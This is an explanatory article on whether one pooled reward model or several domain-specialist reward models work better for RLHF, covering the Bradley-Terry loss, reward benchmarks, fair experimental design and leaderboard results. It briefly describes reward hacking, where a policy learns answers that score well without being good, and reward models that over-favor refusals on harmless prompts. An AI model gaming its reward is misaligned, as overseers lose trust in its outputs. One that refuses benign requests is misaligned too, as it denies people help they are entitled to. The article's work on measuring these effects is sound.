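# One pooled reward model or several domain reward models: what the measurements show

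## What is being compared, and how reward models are scored

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers use it after pretraining, when a language model can already continue a text but has to learn to give answers people want. For most prompts, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such judgments and train a reward model to predict them. The language model being trained (the policy) then learns from the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

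The judgments cover very different kinds of prompts. A chat prompt may call for tact, a dangerous one for a refusal, a math problem for the right number and a coding task for a program that runs. A developer can pool these judgments to train one reward model, or train a separate reward model for each domain and send each prompt to the model for its domain.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer.

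Rejection sampling starts the same way, but the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. The developer must decide how to pick the winners. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives five answers with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. The first rule needs a reward model that ranks answers to the same prompt correctly. The second also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which is hard to ensure when they come from several models.

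Online reinforcement learning repeats the cycle many times. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Then the policy writes new answers. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of the original. This penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and given enough rounds, a policy can find answers that score well without being good.

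### One preference pair, worked through

The usual training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The standard way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength and takes the probability that answer A beats answer B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is written as e raised to a score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

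P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A scalar reward model supplies the score r. Typically it is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log P(better answer beats worse answer)

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave to three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A correct description, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong, and it scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong description scored 4.66.

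For the correct answer and the short wrong one, the score difference is 0.01, so the formula gives a probability of 0.502 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.688. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693, so the model does only slightly better than chance on this pair. For the correct answer and the long wrong one, the difference is −0.18, the probability falls to 0.455 and the loss rises to 0.787. If further training moved that difference to +2, the probability would be 0.881 and the loss 0.127.

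The strength of the training push on a pair equals one minus the probability. It is 0.545 for the misjudged pair and would be 0.119 once the difference reached +2, so the pairs that the model gets wrong affect training the most. In a pooled model, pairs from every domain push on the same weights, so training on one domain can lower accuracy in another, which is called interference.

Adding the same constant to both scores in the formula leaves the probability unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A score of 4.48 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that gets 4.48 from a math model need not be as good as one that gets 4.48 from a chat model. This doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because one model scores all the candidates for a given prompt, but it does affect selection across prompts.

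The other consequence is for testing, where benchmarks usually count a pair as correct whenever the better answer scores higher, however small the gap. By that standard, URM-LLaMa-3-8B got the first comparison right, by a hundredth of a point, and the second wrong.

### Reward models that write

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. Usually, a developer gives a language model instructions, the user's question and two answers, A and B. The model compares the answers in a few sentences, then chooses A or B or declares a tie. It can also rate one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. Some generative reward models are ordinary language models with a suitable prompt, and others have been specially trained as judges.

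Writing out its reasoning lets a generative reward model work through a proof or trace a program before it decides, but this takes more computation than producing a single number. The verdict can also depend on which answer came first, and ratings tend to be coarse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that generative models often gave several candidate answers the same rating.

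None of this settles how to divide the data. A scalar model can be pooled or specialized, and so can a generative one.

### The two designs, and three things that resemble them

A pooled reward model is a single network trained on preference data from several domains together and used to score every prompt. A specialist reward model is trained only or mainly on one domain's data and is meant for that domain. A set of specialists needs a router, the rule or model that decides which specialist scores a given prompt. The router may simply use a label recording which dataset the prompt came from, or it may be a trained model that makes mistakes. Routing errors, such as sending a math problem to the chat specialist, count against the specialist design just as scoring errors do.

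*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) gives two relevant reasons for not relying on a single reward model. No one model is best at everything, and a policy trained against one model can learn to exploit that model's flaws. The paper's example is a pair of generalist models that rank first and second overall on a broad benchmark, with the leader ahead on math and safety but behind on factuality. Both reasons are fair, and they support choosing among available reward models, but they don't establish that splitting the training data by domain produces better ones.

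An ensemble also uses several reward models, but it runs every model on every prompt and combines the results by averaging or voting. With N models, it makes N calls per prompt, while a router makes one. If the models are specialists, the chat model's output also affects the result on math prompts. Wu and Lu warn that disagreement among the models can make the combined signal noisy.

Some reward models, called multi-objective models, give several scores at once, for instance one for correctness and one for verbosity. A multi-objective model trained on mixed data is still a pooled model, because its scores are for different aspects of quality, not different prompt domains.

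A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer against a reference, a test or a rule, for example by comparing a final number with the answer key or by running the code. It does not predict preference. Developers often use verifiers alongside reward models. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA first trained the policy on verifiable rewards in many environments at once, then used a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model to improve its chat.

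*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses "verifier" more loosely, to include reward models that judge whether a solution is correct. Such a model has learned from examples what correct solutions look like, and an incorrect solution that resembles them can fool it. If it has no reference, test or rule to consult when it scores, it is a reward model. The distinction matters because a math "specialist" with access to the answer key will beat almost any pooled reward model, and that result is not evidence about pooling.

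### Four benchmarks and their averages

Public comparisons rely heavily on four benchmarks. Each measures how often a reward model prefers an answer known to be better, but they differ in what they cover and how they combine results into a score.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which has sections for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and a fifth that collects older preference test sets. Each prompt has two answers, so guessing scores 50%. The overall score is an average of the sections, with the older test sets given half weight, and math and code count equally within the reasoning section. The two chat sections together therefore make up 44% of the total, safety 22%, and math and code 11% each.

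RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on the question) and ties. It has no separate domain for code. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Prompts in the ties domain have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model earns credit there for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for separating right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates the right answers from each other. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so a prompt in precise instruction following, which has 160 prompts, counts about three times as much as one in focus, which has 495.

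RM-Bench covers chat, code, math and safety. Each comparison has two answers, so chance is 50%. The benchmark is designed to detect reward models that judge by style. The right and wrong answers each come in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy when the right answer has the richer style, normal when the styles are equal, and hard when the wrong answer has the richer style. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the four domain scores.

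JudgeBench is the smallest, with 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. It has no chat or safety domain. One answer in each pair is objectively right and the other wrong, and the same language model wrote both. The overall score is the percentage of all 350 pairs judged correctly, so knowledge accounts for 44% of it and coding for 12%.

JudgeBench also treats the two types of reward model differently. A scalar model scores each answer separately, and guessing gives 50%. A generative judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. JudgeBench scores for scalar models and generative judges are therefore not strictly comparable.

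### Three meanings of "match"

Suppose someone reports that a pooled reward model matches the specialists. The claim can mean three things.

**Equal accuracy in each domain** means that the pooled model does as well as the math specialist on math, as well as the safety specialist on safety, and so on. This is the most demanding claim about accuracy, and small test sets make it hard to establish. In JudgeBench's coding domain, a single pair changes accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

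**Equal average accuracy** can hide a gain in one domain and a loss in another, and whether two averages are equal depends on how the domains are weighted. If a pooled model is six points better than the specialists on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, six points worse on its coding pairs and level elsewhere, the two tie on a plain mean of the four domains. On JudgeBench's own score, which weights every pair equally, the pooled model is almost two points ahead. A developer building a coding assistant would be worse off with the pooled model. Only equal accuracy in every domain guarantees an equal average under any fixed set of weights.

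**An equally good trained policy** means that the developer trains one policy with the pooled model and another with the specialists, and the two perform equally well. For most developers this is the goal, and a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict it. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 different reward models from the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models, with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69, produced policies that averaged around 60. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that averaged 54.5, barely better than the starting policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's base model, which came from a different line of models than the policy. A pooled model could thus score several points below the specialists on a benchmark and still train an equally good policy, or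 match their accuracy in every domain and train a worse one.

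## How to set up a fair comparison

To learn whether pooling helps or hurts, a developer has to change only how the data are divided. In a matched comparison, the pooled model and the specialists share a base model, training data, training method and tuning effort. A gap between them then comes from the division of the data or from chance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one base model and one training method for every reward model.
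2. Assign each preference pair to exactly one domain.
3. Train one specialist on each domain's pairs, and one pooled model on all the pairs together.
4. Give every model an equally large search over training settings, and pick the final run using held-out data.
5. Test every model on every domain.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, come close to this design, with 74,086 pairs split almost evenly among math, code and safety.

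### The base model

The base model can matter more than anything done to the data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same two preference datasets from several base models. On RewardBench 2's math domain, their best model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama, scored 57.9, while their best built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6. Anyone who compared a Qwen math specialist with a Tulu pooled model could therefore attribute to specialization a 14-point difference that came from the base model. Even a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 69.9, still below the much smaller Qwen model.

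Malik and colleagues had their reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and each reward model slightly favored answers from its own base model or that model's relatives. So if the two designs use different base models, the choice of which models write the test answers can also bias the comparison.

### The same pairs, the same number of times

A fair comparison matches how the preference pairs were selected as well as how many there are. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 700,000 public preference pairs and reached 86.9 on RewardBench. With 80,000 carefully selected pairs, the same base model reached 92.5. A specialist trained on selected data would therefore have an advantage over a pooled model trained on raw data, whether or not pooling itself helps. More data can also help. Malik and colleagues got worse results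 when they cut their datasets down, and better averages when they combined them in full.

In a matched comparison with three equal domains, the pooled model trains on three times as many pairs as each specialist. This is fair because the developer has all the pairs under either design. An extra run that trains the pooled model on only as many pairs as one specialist can help explain a result, but it doesn't represent the choice the developer faces.

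Compute also has to be matched, and giving every run the same number of passes over its data is the better starting point. With one pass each, the pooled run takes as many update steps as the three specialists combined, and both designs use each pair once. If every run instead gets the same number of steps, each specialist makes three passes over its pairs while the pooled model makes one, and the specialists together use three times as much compute as the pooled model.

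### Tuning effort

Malik and colleagues also show how much a poor choice of training settings can lower scores. They trained the same base model on the same dataset with three learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and one, two or three passes over the data. Across the nine runs, the RewardBench 2 average ranged from 49.8 to 63.5, and the math score from 51.9 to 62.3. A developer who tunes one design and runs the other once at default settings could produce a ten-point gap in math from the difference in settings alone.

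A fair comparison gives each model an equally large search over training settings. The searches may well end at different settings, since those that suit 25,000 math pairs may not suit 74,000 mixed ones. Researchers should choose among runs using held-out preference pairs, because choosing the run with the highest benchmark score favors lucky runs. It would also give three specialists an advantage over the pooled model, because they would get three such picks, one per domain, and the pooled model would get only one.

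Unlike the specialists, the pooled run has a weight for each domain, which developers often leave at its default. For a scalar model, the loss averages over pairs, so a domain's default weight is its share of the pairs. In an early, 378,000-pair version of the Skywork data, Liu and colleagues found that one family of synthetic datasets supplied about 93% of the pairs, and worried that it would outweigh the rest.

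If a generative reward model's training averages the loss over all the tokens (word pieces) the model writes, the domain with the longest judgments has the most influence. Su and colleagues drew equal numbers of prompts from three domains, yet math accounted for 63% of the tokens, code for 22% and safety for 15%. Without a correction, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while math accuracy barely changed. They tested the correction on a single model trained to imitate the specialists, so the effect on an ordinary pooled run could be larger or smaller. Still, a pooled model that does worse than a specialist on safety at the default domain weights may only need a higher weight on safety.

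### Test prompts in the training data

A reward model may score well on a benchmark because it has seen the prompts before. According to Lambert, this commonly happens when developers crawl websites that list benchmark questions, or when users put those questions to chatbots whose conversations later become training data. The usual check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in test prompts. *Skywork-Reward* reports 5,402 matches with RewardBench prompts in its own 80,000-pair dataset and 15,349 in the 700,000-pair dataset.

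The effect of such a leak is hard to predict. When Liu and colleagues removed most of the matches and retrained, the average scores of their two models rose by about half a point. The check can also flag examples wrongly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes removing every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, but on inspection about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms.

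Cleaning the preference data can't help if the base model was already trained on the test data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns of this for the Qwen2.5 models and selects its benchmarks by release date to reduce the risk. A matched comparison offers some protection that a comparison between different developers' models lacks, because its two designs share the same base model and therefore the same leaked pairs.

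### Specialists outside their domain

A fair comparison tests the math specialist on other domains too, because the router will sometimes send it prompts that aren't about math. In one run by Su and colleagues, a model trained only on math scored 56.3% on safety, against 76.4% for the safety specialist and 59.9% for the untrained base model. If a router sent 5% of safety prompts to that math model, and those prompts were typical, accuracy on safety would fall by 5% of the 20-point gap, or one point. That could cancel a small advantage over the pooled model.

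The off-domain scores also show whether the domains are distinct. If the code specialist judges math as well as the math specialist, separating the two domains has gained nothing. Meta published a table of scores for both Llama 2 reward models on each other's domains as well as their own.

### How large a gap could be luck

Even a perfectly matched comparison uses a limited number of test prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger population of similar prompts. If a model gets a share p of n prompts right, the standard error and the 95% interval are:

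standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

The top model in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results scored 77.6% on 183 math prompts. Its standard error is √(0.776 × 0.224 / 183) = 0.031, so the interval is about ±6 points, from 71.6% to 83.6%. The same calculation for its other domains gives:

| Domain | Prompts | Score (%) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
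| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | ±7.3 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | ±1.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | ±3.2 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | ±1.1 |

The table omits ties, whose score is not a simple share of right answers. Safety has a narrow interval mainly because its score is so high; with only 183 prompts, the interval would still be ±2.6 percentage points. The formula is less accurate near 100%, where the Wilson interval is more reliable. For the safety score, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 98.0%. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) implements it.

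These intervals are for accuracy on future prompts of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, which has a narrower interval. A developer choosing a reward model needs the wider interval, for generalized accuracy.

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score. If two models each score around 77.6% on math, the interval for the difference is ±8.5 points, assuming the results are independent. Detecting a true gap of three points 80% of the time would take about 3,000 math prompts.

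The formula also assumes that the test items are independent. RM-Bench's 4,761 math comparisons come from 529 prompts, with nine comparisons per prompt. If a model tended to get all nine right or all nine wrong, the true interval would be three times as wide as the interval from the formula. Miller corrects for this by calculating the error by cluster, which here means by prompt.

### Why a paired test is sharper

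Two models that take the same test find many of the same items easy or hard. A paired test uses this by looking only at the items on which they disagree. Suppose a math specialist gets 142 of the 183 prompts right (77.6%) and the pooled model 131 (71.6%), as follows:

| | Pooled right | Pooled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right | 126 | 16 |
| Specialist wrong | 5 | 36 |

The gap is 6.0 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval is ±8.9 points, and the gap could easily be luck. But the models did equally well on 162 prompts, which therefore don't help determine which is better. The other 21 split 16 to 5. If the models were equally good, each of the 21 would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this lopsided would occur only 2.7% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. The paired interval for the gap, 6.0 ± 4.8 points, also excludes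 zero.

Pairing helps less when the models disagree more. With the same totals but a split of 30 to 19, the interval would be ±7.4 and the gap could again be due to chance. A reader therefore needs the item-by-item results, or at least the four counts.

Without them, the standard error of a single model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the standard error of a paired difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of language models. If this also holds for reward models, the intervals in the first table can be used as rough thresholds for a difference, about 6 points on math and 1.7 on safety.

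Generative reward models add their own noise because their judgment of the same pair can change from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. On a coding benchmark of 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points unpaired, 8 points paired, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the model being tested.

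### Chance in training, and many tests at once

A paired test shows whether two particular models differ, but retraining either design with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes, and in each pair the RewardBench 2 averages differ by about a point. Scores in a single domain probably vary more. Comparing the designs therefore requires several training runs of each.

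Testing many domains also produces false alarms. With six independent domains and a 5% threshold in each, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 26%. Corrections such as Holm's method require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine language models ranked on a benchmark of 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

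The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence that the two models match. In the 30-to-19 example, the specialist could be anywhere from 13 points ahead to one point behind. To show that a pooled model matches a specialist, a developer should decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, say two points, and collect enough prompts for the whole interval to fall within two points of zero.

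### What a published comparison must report

A comparison can support either design only if it gives:

- the base model and training method of every reward model;
- the number of pairs in each domain, and whether the pool contains exactly the specialists' pairs;
- the number of passes over the data, the settings tried for each model and the rule for choosing the final run;
- the domain weights in the pooled run, and whether the developer tried others;
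- the check for test prompts in the training data, and what it found;
- every model's score on every domain, with the number of test prompts;
- the router's error rate, or a statement that known labels did the routing;
- paired differences with 95% intervals, from more than one training run per design.

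## What the public leaderboards show

A public leaderboard ranks reward models from many developers on the same benchmark. The entries differ in base model, training data and tuning, so leaderboards are far from matched comparisons. They do show how well pooled reward models now score in each domain, and therefore what scores a domain reward model would have to beat.

### RewardBench 2 by domain

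In 2025 Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on RewardBench 2 and published domain scores for the 21 with the highest averages. The table lists the top six and, in the last row, the model with the highest safety score.

| Reward model | Math | Factuality | Safety | Precise instruction following | Ties | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
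| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 48.8 | 90.6 | 97.0 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 74.0 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 50.6 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 96.4 | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 37.5 | 81.8 | 91.7 | 75.3 |

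The leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a pooled scalar model with 8 billion parameters. It has the best score in precise instruction following and in focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12.2 points higher in math, and the two LMUnit models do as well or better in factuality and ties. All three are general-purpose models rather than domain specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to judge answers, and the LMUnit models are generative evaluators about nine times the size of the Skywork model.

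Precise instruction following is the hardest domain, and 14 of the 21 models get fewer than half of its prompts right. These prompts set constraints, such as answering without the letter u, and Malik and colleagues used small programs to check whether answers obeyed them. Developers can use such programs during training too. Because the programs will beat any reward model on these prompts, the low scores are a weak argument for training a specialist reward model.

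### What perfect routing would add

Suppose a developer could send every prompt to the listed model that scores highest in its domain. The average would be:

(89.8 + 87.2 + 96.9 + 66.3 + 90.6 + 98.4) / 6 = 88.2

The best single model averages 84.1, and perfect routing would add 4.1 points. Math accounts for 2.0 of those points, ties for 1.6 and factuality for 0.4. Safety adds almost nothing because the top model there leads by only one prompt out of 450.

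A real router would gain less, because the calculation picks each winner by its score on the test set, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high by chance. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 75% on math and made independent errors, the best of them would typically score about 80% on RewardBench 2's 183 math prompts. Gemini's lead in math is too large for chance to explain, but the lead in factuality might well disappear on new prompts. The calculation also assumes that the router never makes a mistake, which is hard to believe for ties. The router would have to detect that a request to name a color of the rainbow has several right answers, although it looks much like any other factual question.

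Hardly any of the 4.1 points of headroom comes from specialization. Malik and colleagues mark six of the 21 entries as language models acting as judges, including Gemini and LMUnit. Without those six, the best domain scores average about 85.5 and the headroom shrinks to 1.3 points, nearly all of it in the Ties domain. Among the seven Skywork models on the list, it is 0.3 points. Most of the headroom therefore reflects the difference between small scalar reward models and large generative ones, and a developer could capture it by training a better pooled model.

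The figure may be too low because the list ranks models by their averages, so a specialist could be the best available judge of math and still not appear. A math specialist that scored 95 on math and 60 in every other domain would average 65.8, while the model in 21st place averages 72.5. The 21 models don't include Qwen2.5-Math-RM or the reward models from the AceMath and AceCoder projects, all of which were built for math or code.

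### The standings in 2026

A year later, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compared several kinds of reward model, and no scalar model scored above the Skywork model's 84.1. *PoEM* (September 2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, uses the Skywork model as the large reward model in its experiments. In 2025, a variant of the Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs had scored 86.5 in the developers' own tests.

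The newer competitors are general-purpose language models that choose their criteria to suit the prompt. Skill-RM gives such a model, Qwen3.5-27B, a written procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists and tools. The model classifies the prompt, opens the relevant parts of the library, records its findings on each criterion and then decides. It scores 85.0 on RewardBench 2, compared with 81.1 when the same model acts as an ordinary judge and 77.7 when Chen and colleagues paste the library's contents into its prompt.

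This bears on the choice between pooled and specialist models because a specialist offers both weights tuned to one domain and criteria that fit it, while Skill-RM, a single model, has only the fitting criteria. Irrelevant criteria apparently make a judge less accurate, and letting it select the relevant ones helps. When Chen and colleagues also supplied material for individual prompts, such as reference answers or the output of a checking program, the RewardBench 2 score rose to 86.0 and the JudgeBench score rose from 82.1 to 89.7, though this material makes the system partly a verifier.

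Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, learn the criteria from preference pairs. Their method builds a bank of about a thousand written criteria, each meant to tell a better answer from a close competitor. A small network reads the prompt and picks six, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, applies them to the answers. These are the scores on five of RewardBench 2's domains:

| Judge | Factuality | Precise instruction following | Math | Safety | Focus |
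|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 64.1 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 76.6 | 67.5 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with learned criteria | 80.6 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 | 87.5 |

The learned criteria raise the score for precise instruction following by 14.4 points and lower the score for safety by 10.9. The training pairs covered general requests, code, multilingual tasks and science, but not safety, and criteria learned mostly from helpful answers could easily favor a full reply where a refusal is right. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same criteria raised the judge's accuracy on the safety pairs of another benchmark, RubricBench, from 60.0 to 83.8. Sun and colleagues attribute the Skywork model's strength in safety to a dedicated set of safety preference data, which can be added to a pooled model's training set as easily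 as to a specialist's.

If 81.9 replaces 66.3 in the routing calculation, the average of the best domain scores rises from 88.2 to 90.8. But the two numbers may not measure the same thing. A scalar model that guesses gets 25% on RewardBench 2. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a stricter rule for judges that compare answers in pairs, in which the right answer must beat each of the three wrong ones and every comparison is run in both orders. If both verdicts have to favor the right answer each time, a judge that guesses would succeed on 1.6% of prompts. Sun and colleagues report plain pairwise accuracy, for which guessing normally gives 50%. Part of the gap between a scalar model and a pairwise judge can therefore come from the scoring rule.

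RubricBench also covers code, which RewardBench 2 leaves out. Its 1,147 pairs were selected so that superficial features mislead the judge. The Skywork model gets 77.5% of the safety pairs right but only 52.0% of the code pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who wanted to train a coding assistant could not have learned of this weakness from the model's RewardBench 2 scores.

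### High averages and uneven domains

Three well-known reward models from 2024 show how little an average can say about a domain. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, list their scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench:

| Reward model | RewardBench average | RewardBench reasoning | RM-Bench average | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 96.1 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 91.9 |
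| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 93.6 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 86.6 | 92.8 | 67.1 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 49.7 | 85.5 |

The Skywork and InternLM2 models have almost the same RM-Bench average, but InternLM2 is 16.7 points better at math. InternLM2 also beats Nemotron at math by 11.6 points with about a fiftieth of the parameters, though it does no better than guessing on code.

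RewardBench's reasoning section ranks the three models in the opposite order from RM-Bench's math domain. Half of the RewardBench section is code. The other half is math and pairs reference solutions written by people with faulty ones written by a language model, so a reward model can get many pairs right by detecting which solution a person wrote. InternLM2 scores 85.4 on RM-Bench's easy comparisons but 45.1, worse than chance, on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the richer style.

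Even a score for a single domain can combine different skills. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) divides RM-Bench's 441 safety prompts into two kinds. In 284 of them, the request is harmful and the right answer is to refuse. The other 157 only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the right answer is to help. A reward model that favors refusals too strongly will do well on the first group and badly on the second, but a single safety score will hide the difference.

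Choosing the best of these three models in each RM-Bench domain gives an average of 73.5, which is 4.0 points above Nemotron alone. That gain was a reasonable argument for routing among them in 2024. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a single pooled model released the following year, scores 92.8, which is 23.3 points above Nemotron and almost six times the gain from perfect routing among the older models.

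On some benchmarks, routing among existing models would gain nothing. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models favor the kind of answer a user wants. For each task, language models write four answers in different styles. Another model then writes four versions of the prompt, each of which makes a different answer the best fit. In a task about what armed robbery is, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model has to pick the best fit from the four answers, so guessing gives 25%.

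| Reward model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 51.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, best of four scoring methods | 50.0 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

The Qwen3 version of the Skywork model leads in all four domains and ranks above all the other entries in Zhou and Li's main results, but it trails the Llama version by 5.7 points on RewardBench 2.

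The domain names mean something different in RMGAP. Zhou and Li checked the math and code answers for correctness, so the reward model must choose among right answers by style. They also kept only harmless prompts in the safety domain and removed refusals, so the Llama version's 51.8 on safety doesn't contradict its 96.7 on RewardBench 2. A math specialist that is good at spotting wrong solutions would gain nothing from that skill on RMGAP. Developers need to check what a "reasoning" or "safety" score measures before drawing any conclusion about specialists from it.

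### Reward models built for one domain

The clearest published win for specialists comes from very small models. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, started from ModernBERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions and fills in missing words. The input contains an instruction, two answers and a sentence stating that the better option is choice "blank". The model fills the blank with 0 or 1. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, then trained one pooled model on all the data, and searched over training settings for each. The scores are accuracies on RewardBench prompts, with both chat sections merged:

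| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One pooled model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three smaller specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

When each specialist is the same size as the pooled model, the specialists score higher by 7.8 points in chat, 14.5 in reasoning and 10.1 in safety. Their mean score is 10.8 points higher, while perfect routing would add only 4.1 points on RewardBench 2. Capacity may be part of the reason, since the three large specialists together have three times as many parameters as the pooled model. The three smaller specialists have 450 million parameters in total, close to the pooled model's 400 million, and their mean score is only 2.8 points higher. They are ahead in chat and reasoning and slightly behind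 in safety.

Training method also differed. The best reasoning specialist used DoRA, which adjusts a model through a small set of added weights, and the other specialists did not. Being able to choose a method for each domain is an advantage of training separate models, but the 14.5-point gap in reasoning therefore combines the effects of dividing the data and choosing a method to suit it.

Chat was the specialists' weakest domain. Pan suspects this was because good public preference data for conversation is scarce and the base model had not been trained to converse. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because training first on ordinary conversations raised the chat score from 78.8 to 83.9. More chat pairs or a better starting model might help a pooled model just as much. Pan also tried combining the specialists by averaging their weights, but no resulting model did well in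 all domains.

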